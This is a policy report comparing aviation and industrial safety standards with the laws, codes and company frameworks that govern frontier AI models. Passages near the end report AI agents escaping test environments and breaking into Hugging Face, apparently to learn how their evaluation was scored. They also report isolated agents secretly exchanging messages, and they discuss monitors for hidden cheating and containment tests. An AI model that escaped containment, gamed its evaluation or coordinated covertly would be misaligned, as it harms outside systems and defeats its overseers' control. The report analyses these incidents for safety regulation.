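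The committee began by publishing background documents. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (April 2021) analyses why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. The committee followed it in December 2024 with a 25-page taxonomy, which is not intended to give guidance, objectives or safety considerations, according to SAE International (2024). The committee had therefore published no requirements after five and a half years.

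SAE will publish the standard as ARP6983, and EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, and EUROCAE now gives a date of 31 December.

The committee's 2025 presentation describes the limits of the seventh draft. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. A company cannot use the standard if its hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than Level C, because the committee wants to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. A second issue is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

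The limit is less restrictive for small aircraft than it sounds. EUROCAE explains that in many general aviation aircraft, a component may need to meet only Level C even if its failure would be catastrophic. A learned component that met the draft could therefore be used on a light aircraft even where its failure might kill everyone on board.

Unlike DO-178B, which set no error rates, the draft defines safety in machine learning by performance thresholds and acceptable error. This approach is easier to defend at Level C than at Level A. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could record enough failure-free hours to support the Level C guideline of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour in roughly eighteen months. For Level A, they would need thousands of years. The draft's limit of Level C therefore falls roughly where testing becomes feasible, though the committee does not give this as its reason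 for stopping there. The calculation also assumes that future flights will resemble the recorded ones, which is risky for a neural network.

The first issue does not cover attacks on AI systems. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) had called it imperative to include cybersecurity from the start. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, but it will produce a separate report. Human factors will also get a separate report. The trade association asked for more than the committee could agree on in time, so it is hard to blame industry as a whole for the omission.

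### What EASA asks for instead

EASA began its own work without waiting for the committee. In *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, Barr and Imroz (2025) trace that work to an internal task force set up in October 2018. EASA published its first roadmap in February 2020 and a concept paper with detailed objectives in December 2021.

By then companies had proposed putting neural networks in aircraft systems. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, which EASA uses when its normal rules do not adequately cover something new. It requires applicants under the rules for small aeroplanes to show that they meet every applicable objective in the concept paper. EASA had turned guidance into a condition of certification within four months, when the committee had published only its gap analysis.

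A second edition of the concept paper followed in March 2024. In November 2025 EASA proposed general rules on trustworthy AI for all of aviation, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, and EUROCAE hopes authorities will accept the finished standard as a means of compliance.

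Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA at length on what it proposed. The table compares this with the DO-178C practices that no longer work for a learned component:

| DO-178C | EASA's proposal |
|---|---|
| Write requirements detailed enough to code from | Define the conditions in which the system will operate, and collect data that accurately represent them |
| Trace the code to the requirements | Keep the data traceable, control their quality and labels, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent |
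| Test against the requirements and measure structural coverage | Verify performance and robustness |
| Analyse each change and repeat the affected checks | Allow no learning in service; train offline and introduce updates through a controlled process |
| Report certain faults after approval | Set performance indicators and monitor the system continuously for deviations |

For the camera system, the company might define its operating conditions as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of altitudes. It would then have to show that its pictures covered all of these, including awkward combinations such as a white aircraft over snow. An inspector can check whether the test pictures were kept out of training, which is at least as clear-cut as checking MC/DC. It is harder to check whether the pictures are representative, because the company has to think of snow before it can notice that snow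 is missing. This approach therefore shares DO-178's main weakness.

EASA also accepts that engineers may not be able to explain a model fully. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, a draft of EASA's 2021 concept paper, says the remaining safety risk may then need to be addressed in another way. One option is a conventional monitor or backup. This works well when the check is simple. If a network suggests how steeply to bank, a few lines of ordinary code can reject a dangerous angle. Code that simple cannot check whether a picture contains an aircraft, so the backup would have to be the pilot or different equipment, such as a receiver for other aircraft's radio signals.

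The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. Halldale reports that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their results. Read literally, that would exclude most neural networks. The association makes a stronger point when it warns that a system might reach the limits of its operating conditions and produce an unfounded answer without alerting the crew. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would help, but somebody would have to show that the monitor itself was reliable.

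Few systems have tested these rules in practice. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that an AI system for detecting traffic might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists the agency's recent work on AI but doesn't mention such an approval.

### The FAA

The FAA has moved more slowly. In 2024 it published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and favours introducing AI step by step. It is a plan for developing methods and gives companies no objectives to meet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty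 about how to certify these technologies with confidence. The FAA supports the joint committee, which suggests that it may recognise ED-324, as it did DO-178C, but American applicants do not yet have an equivalent of EASA's published objectives.

### Functional safety and road vehicles

The international committees for functional safety began with a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. In the second situation, a refinery could let a neural network run a process and use an ordinary SIL 2 trip to shut the process down if necessary. The trip could meet IEC 61508 in the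 normal way, and nobody would have to prove much about the network.

Ladkin (2021) wrote in *Current Affairs in Standardisation* that the report had been "about to be published" in April 2021, but it did not come out until January 2024. He complained that large companies were sending representatives who had known nothing about the technology a couple of years before. He had introduced many of them to NASA's work in the 1990s and 2000s on networks that learned while controlling real aircraft, including an F-15. The delay supports his view that the committees were struggling with the subject.

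The more ambitious successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain binding requirements for anyone who claims to follow it. Its first part is titled "Requirements", and ISO and the IEC registered it in May 2024. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification covers all types of AI technology unless otherwise stated, with specific details on machine learning.

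IEC 61508 barely covers AI. The software tables of the 2010 edition list AI as a way of correcting faults and recommend against it from SIL 2 upwards. In 2021 Ladkin still considered it an open question whether and how the third edition should cover machine learning, and he preferred a separate document. The 61508 Association's short summary of work on the edition expected in early 2027 does not mention AI. TS 22440 will probably contain most of the detail.

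The car industry finished sooner, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers training data as well as the model. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. This helps explain the speed, but also makes the document weaker evidence of what an entire industry will agree to.

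### Speed and strictness

If ED-324 appears in December 2026, it will have taken seven and a half years, compared with about three for DO-178B and fifteen for IEC 61508. The comparison with DO-178B is a little unfair, because that committee could build on two earlier versions and a decade of certifying software. Ladkin argues that standards don't suit new technology, since a standard is supposed to describe techniques that industry has already mastered. On that view, the AI committees are slow because they started before the techniques were ready.

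ED-324 will be more cautious than DO-178B in one respect. Under DO-178B, companies could use software for the most dangerous functions if they did enough work, but under the new draft no amount of work would justify a learned component at Level A or B. The companies on the committee were willing to leave the most critical uses of their own technology outside the standard. They probably gave up little, because EASA also proposes to limit how critical an AI system can be at first. Leaving out Levels A and B also meant the committee didn't have to decide what evidence would be good enough for Level A, which is the question most like the one settled in DO-178B.

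SAE calls its version of ED-324 a recommended practice, but that doesn't prevent it from carrying regulatory weight. The Air Current notes that regulators already accept another recommended practice, on the safety assessment of aircraft systems, as a means of compliance. ED-324's objectives will depend on how dangerous a failure would be, and if authorities recognise it in the same way, a company that chooses it will have to meet them. Much of the content also has a regulatory origin or counterpart. SAE Update describes work to map the draft's objectives to those in EASA's concept paper, which already applied to some projects through special conditions. As with DO-178B, a committee is writing demanding requirements while regulators who can refuse certification help shape them.

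General-purpose models do not fit any of this work well. The first issue of ED-324 does not cover large language models, because developers train them mostly to predict text without human labels and then refine them, often with reinforcement learning. EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that generative AI will come later. EASA (2026) says the draft third edition of its concept paper, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present.

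TS 22440 has a broader scope and could apply to a language model, but only where the model performs a safety function, helps to design one, or controls equipment that a safety function protects. All of these committees assess AI as part of a particular system with a known purpose. An engineer can list the conditions in which a camera must recognise other aircraft, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same for everything its customers might ask it to do.

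## Legal backing for frontier AI standards

No committee standard exists for general-purpose models, so lawmakers who want to control frontier AI cannot cite one, as the FAA did with DO-178, and have passed laws without one. As of early December 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of the most capable models and restrict the sale of those models, and American states can impose smaller penalties. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord. None of these authorities requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, and it was this kind of requirement that did the most to make DO-178 hard to avoid.

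### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

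Article 55 sets the aim and leaves the method to another document, much as section 25.1309 does for aircraft. For now that document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its drafters as independent experts who consulted many interested parties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter say that the Commission appointed them to lead the drafting. Developers could comment, but the experts did not need their agreement, so the code is not a consensus standard. Martyn Thomas wanted a similar arrangement for IEC 61508.

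A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, though a short delay is allowed in some cases. However, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which aircraft manufacturers cannot do because the FAA sets the limits.

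The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The FAA treats alternatives to DO-178 similarly, but it wants to agree on the alternative before the work starts.

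Parts of the Code are also hard to interpret. One of the ten commitments in its safety chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026, when companies had already been following the Code for over a year. The report discusses how companies should interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for the measure that most needs clarification. Applicants under DO-178A had a similar problem, which DO-178B reduced by adding specific objectives.

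### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving it misleading information, or refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and the maximum for larger companies is about eleven days' revenue.

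Under Article 93 the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not require a company to wait for an evaluation, so a model can go on sale while officials are still reading the report on it.

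The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the office has opened complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

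On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office may therefore be asking for records that nobody kept, whereas an FAA engineer can ask for the records behind an approval.

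Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act, but the Act requires only an evaluation, which the company may be able to do internally. The Code sets a firmer expectation of outside testing but allows exceptions. A company that has not signed the Code can therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

This makes it important that officials can check what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Virkkunen's account supports them, at least on incidents.

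### Late standards from JTC 21

A harmonised standard would give developers a firmer legal position than the Code, because following it would bring a presumption of conformity. The AI Act allows such standards for general-purpose models, but the work so far has been about high-risk systems. A revised request from the European Commission to the standards bodies refers to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for those systems.

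The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) considerably exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything". Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, on quality management, so a company could earn it without showing that its system was accurate or secure.

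The rest of the standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

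In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says late standards were one of the reasons. Companies that disliked the high-risk rules therefore gained time partly because a committee was slow, though there is no evidence that any of them slowed it deliberately. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. In aviation, by contrast, manufacturers would still have needed to satisfy the FAA before their aircraft could enter service, even if RTCA had taken five more years over DO-178B.

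Outsiders have also found JTC 21 hard to follow. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee. In November the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). RTCA's committees, by contrast, had to announce their meetings and open them to the public.

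The European Commission does have some control over the result. According to its *General FAQ*, it reviews the substance of each standard before listing it, so it can withhold the presumption of conformity from a weak one. The FAA can similarly choose whether to recognise an edition of DO-178.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name any. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state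 about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 is closest to the American process safety rule, under which an employer chooses a standard and OSHA holds the employer to it. But OSHA can object that the chosen standard is not good engineering practice. SB 53 gives California much less basis for objecting to a weak framework if the company publishes it honestly and follows it.

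New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let the state argue that a particular model should never have been released, though it would not have required companies to get models approved first. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's, although companies must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

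Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). These audits could address the weakness of relying on companies' own declarations, but without a technical standard, auditors may only be able to check whether a company followed its own framework.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to organise this kind of checking. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over harm the model caused. That would have rewarded certification without requiring it, rather like the presumption of conformity for machines. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and limited their ties to the companies they audit. Neither bill would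 have let California block a model's release.

State laws may also prove fragile. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors will assess both, and an independent committee of the board will review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

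The outside auditors and the board committee would help a company that lacks them. But the one-page accord cannot contain anything like the 71 objectives of DO-178C's Level A, and the companies can decide how thorough an audit has to be. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration chose this approach deliberately. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

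The accord could still have some legal effect. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announced that outsiders had audited its controls when they had not might face a deception case. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that openly described a superficial audit.

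Several things have changed since September:

- In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches.
- The chair, Jay Clayton, said its first meeting set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).
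- Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin date them to 16 October.
- Eight state attorneys general and then Texas sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The courts have not decided these cases.

Even if Congress made incident reporting compulsory, the federal government would still have less power over frontier models than the Commission has.

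### Britain and China

Britain has no law on frontier models, and the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on them. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to provide. The institute has specialists, as HSE does, but it cannot order a company to stop.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers basic security. The standards committee's earlier document on the subject called for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable, which an official can check. But the questions mostly concern illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination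 and similar problems, so a model that can break into computers could still pass. A committee's standard can therefore be combined with a check before release, but the check is useful only for the dangers the standard covers.

### The routes compared

| Route | Approval before release or use | Named technical standard | Inspector with access | Sanction | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
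| Aviation certification | Yes | DO-178C, with alternatives | Yes | No certificate | – |
| British major hazard sites | Authorities examine a safety report and can stop a start-up | IEC 61511, as good practice | Yes | Order to stop; prosecution | – |
| American process safety rule | No | The employer chooses | Yes | Citation | – |
| EU machinery law | Outside assessment for some products | EN ISO 13849-1 or EN 62061, both optional | Mostly after sale | Restrictions on sale | – |
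| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | No | None; voluntary Code | The Commission can demand information and model access | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | British major hazard sites |
| US state laws | No | None; the company's own framework | Independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California | American process safety rule |
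| White House accord | No | None | Auditors under the company's own arrangements | None | ISO 26262 in the US, with far less detail |
| Britain | No | None | Government testers, by agreement | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| China | Assessment and filing for many public services | GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | Fines or suspension of the service | Aviation certification, in timing only |

The AI Act resembles the rules for major hazard sites because the company has to explain its own safety measures to a regulator that can intervene later. The British rules for these sites are stricter in one way, because authorities must close a site with seriously deficient measures, whereas the Commission can choose whether to restrict a model. The AI Act's high-risk rules are more like machinery law, since both rely on harmonised standards.

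### Whether these laws could do what section 25.1309 did

Supporters of the current laws can point out that section 25.1309 is also short and general, and depends on an FAA circular to connect it to DO-178. If a committee wrote a good standard for frontier models, the Commission could likewise list it without asking the European Parliament for a new law. Developers who didn't follow the standard would then have to justify a different approach to an authority that could fine them.

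The first DO-178, published in 1982, was vague too, and DO-178B took ten years and two more editions to arrive. By this comparison, the 2025 Code may be no worse a start. IEC 61508 also spread through British industry even though HSE does not certify most companies' protection systems before use.

Critics can reply that companies have less to fear from a check that comes after release. An aircraft manufacturer waits and loses money until the FAA is satisfied with the evidence, whereas the Commission has to ask questions, hear the company's side and prove a breach, and the model can remain on sale in the meantime. Developers often replace their best models within months, so a model might no longer matter commercially by the time an investigation ends. A company might also risk losing eleven days' revenue if it expected to gain more by releasing first.

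The critics are right about incentives, but a law can make companies follow a demanding standard without requiring prior approval. American carmakers adopted ISO 26262 without such approval. However, they had a detailed standard to adopt, and frontier developers have no equivalent. Giving the Commission a veto would not create one. Without a standard, officials would have to decide case by case whether a model was safe enough, and companies would probably get the inconsistent answers that made DO-178A so frustrating.

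Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In aviation, even a prototype needs a special certificate before a test flight. A comparable rule for AI would require permission before a company gave a powerful model access to tools and networks, whether or not it planned to release the model. The rules for major hazard sites are a better guide than type certification because they apply to a dangerous operation from the day it starts, even if the company never sells the product.

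## Whether frontier AI developers could agree on demanding requirements

The committees behind DO-178B and IEC 61508 had advantages besides the law. They could start from earlier guidance. The equipment they were writing about had a known purpose, which made it easier to set objectives that an outsider could check. The technology also changed slowly enough for a standard to stay useful for ten or twenty years.

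### What the developers' frameworks have in common

Frontier AI developers have already put some of their practice in writing. In a safety framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets thresholds, and says what it will do if a model crosses one. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared twelve of these frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) repeats METR's counts: all twelve had some mechanism for accountability, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

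*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The companies were ahead in some ways. Several frameworks provide for testing by outsiders, or for quick checks that trigger a deeper evaluation, which the standards rarely mention. But under the standards, companies are meant to work out how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The frameworks mostly describe thresholds in words, and seldom explain why a threshold is where it is or what a test result implies about likelihood or severity.

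The frameworks also differ in what they promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists differences in how often companies evaluate their models, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether their possible responses include deleting a model or only pausing its development. The thresholds for cyberattacks, in the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, show how far apart three leading companies were:

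| Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
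| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; an earlier version had described the danger but left the threshold undecided |

These differences had a visible effect in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it did not require any precautions on these grounds. Anthropic may still have taken as many precautions as OpenAI.

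Developers' wording on biological weapons is more alike, though that may not help much. Anthropic said in April that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower of its two thresholds, and that "many models already" passed the upper one if it was read literally. Anthropic was unsure how to apply its own text, whereas the trouble with DO-178A was that companies and authorities disagreed about what it meant.

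Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to just under half. Where a company had published an account of its revision, 64% of the material changes could not be clearly identified from it, and 30% were not mentioned even vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

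Zhu's figures need some caution, because Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. But whatever the exact percentages, an AI developer can drop a commitment from its own framework, which Boeing cannot do by itself with an objective in DO-178C.

A committee could fix much of this with enough work. The frameworks are perhaps at the stage DO-178 had reached in the 1980s, because they cover similar subjects but there is no agreement on what a company must show.

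### Whether evaluations can serve as objectives

An engineer measuring MC/DC has a complete list of the decisions in the program and knows when the tests have covered them all. Nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do, so a developer cannot say that its evaluations cover, say, 90% of the model's capabilities.

Some evaluations could still give a committee a clear dividing line. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies apply stronger safeguards if a model completes the simulated network attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. One success would show that the model can complete the attack, but repeated failures would be weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty,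 but the model might also fail because the testers gave it poor tools.

Connecting such a test to actual harm is harder. Anterola and colleagues use a calculation that an IEC 61508 engineer would recognise:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They add this up for several kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI, and estimate that public access to the most capable models causes about $68 billion in extra harm a year. The engineers designing a tank trip can look up how often valves stick, but most of the inputs here are the researchers' own estimates, which they describe as illustrative. Even the harm from existing cybercrime, which they start by putting at $500 billion a year, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

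For biological weapons, they decline to give a number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies useful information, and there are no agreed tests for the later, physical stages of an attack. A model that helps a great deal with planning might barely change the chance that the whole attack succeeds. More research could improve these estimates, though some of it would be hard to do safely.

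Better reporting would be easier to agree on. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier review of developers' reports in which none met all the standard criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

Levy and Perl want regulators to set a maximum probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then make small random changes to inputs and estimate how often the system gets the wrong answer. On small networks, its estimates came within 1% of the exact value. The method could suit a camera system that operates a car's brakes, but it is a poor fit for frontier models. It assumes errors arise by accident, while much of the danger from a frontier model comes from people who deliberately look for requests that make it fail. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial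 changes in format made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time, so a good result on one version of a test may not hold for the next.

Unlike a valve in a proof test, a model can also interfere with its own test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, according to an independent investigation that METR published in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out of its reasoning, and that the company now measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour. More testing alone will not remove this problem, because it comes from the technology being tested.

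### Models without a defined function

Under both DO-178 and IEC 61508, engineers start with a particular function and work out what happens if it fails. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates why this matters with a humanoid robot, whose hazards and necessary precautions depend on where it is used. In a care home, engineers would limit the force it can use on frail people. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

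Developers of frontier models usually start a safety assessment from what a model can do, such as automating cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities are not hazards in the engineering sense, because the same ability can be harmful or useful depending on the setting. They knew of no "underlying safety science" for this approach comparable to tracing how faults lead to failures. Even a car motor is hard to analyse before anyone knows which car it will go into, and a language model has far more possible uses.

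They do think the two fields can learn from each other. Safety engineers have long looked for a single cause that could disable two protections at once, and AI developers could examine their safeguards the same way. If a company builds two content filters from the same model, one cleverly worded request may get past both.

Parts of a developer's work also have a definite function. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It contains them with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape. An IEC 61508 engineer could treat the containment as a safety function that stops any model in training from reaching the internet, and the escape attempts as its proof test.

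If about 300 escape attempts in such a test all failed, the company could be 95% confident that the chance of escape is below 1% per attempt. But METR put the number of agents in the July evaluation at about 1,200, and at 1% each, about a dozen would escape. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any of them escaping is below 1%, the company would need around 360,000 failed attempts and no successes. A company with enough computers might manage that many, whereas nobody can wait the 500,000 years it would take to test flight software.

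The calculation assumes that the agents act independently and that the next model is no better at escaping, and neither assumption is safe. METR found that the 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A valve's failure rate stays much the same from year to year, but a developer's next model is meant to be more capable, so the company would have to repeat the test with each new model. It would still learn little about how that model behaves once customers are using it.

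### Committees and four-month doublings

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete 80% of the time doubles about every four months. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in the three years that DO-178B took. The trend may not last, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. But even in three years, let alone the fifteen that IEC 61508 needed, the models a committee was writing requirements for would probably change greatly.

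Tests can become outdated even faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never completed the simulated network attack in ten attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed it six times. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Company frameworks are much easier to update, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its own. But Zhu's study shows that quick revisions also make it easier to weaken a commitment.

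A committee could reduce the problem by putting lasting requirements in the main standard and the tests in a separate document that it could replace every few months. The DO-178C committee did something similar with its supplements. A rule that an independent person must check the evidence was still useful twenty years after DO-178B, and would probably suit an AI model several generations from now. This arrangement would not help with dangers nobody has thought of yet, so the committee would also need a quick way to respond to incidents.

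### Rivals and shared incidents

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make agreement easier. SC-167's membership list had about 270 names, while three or four companies could agree on a common rule in a few meetings. They also have some reason to want one. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

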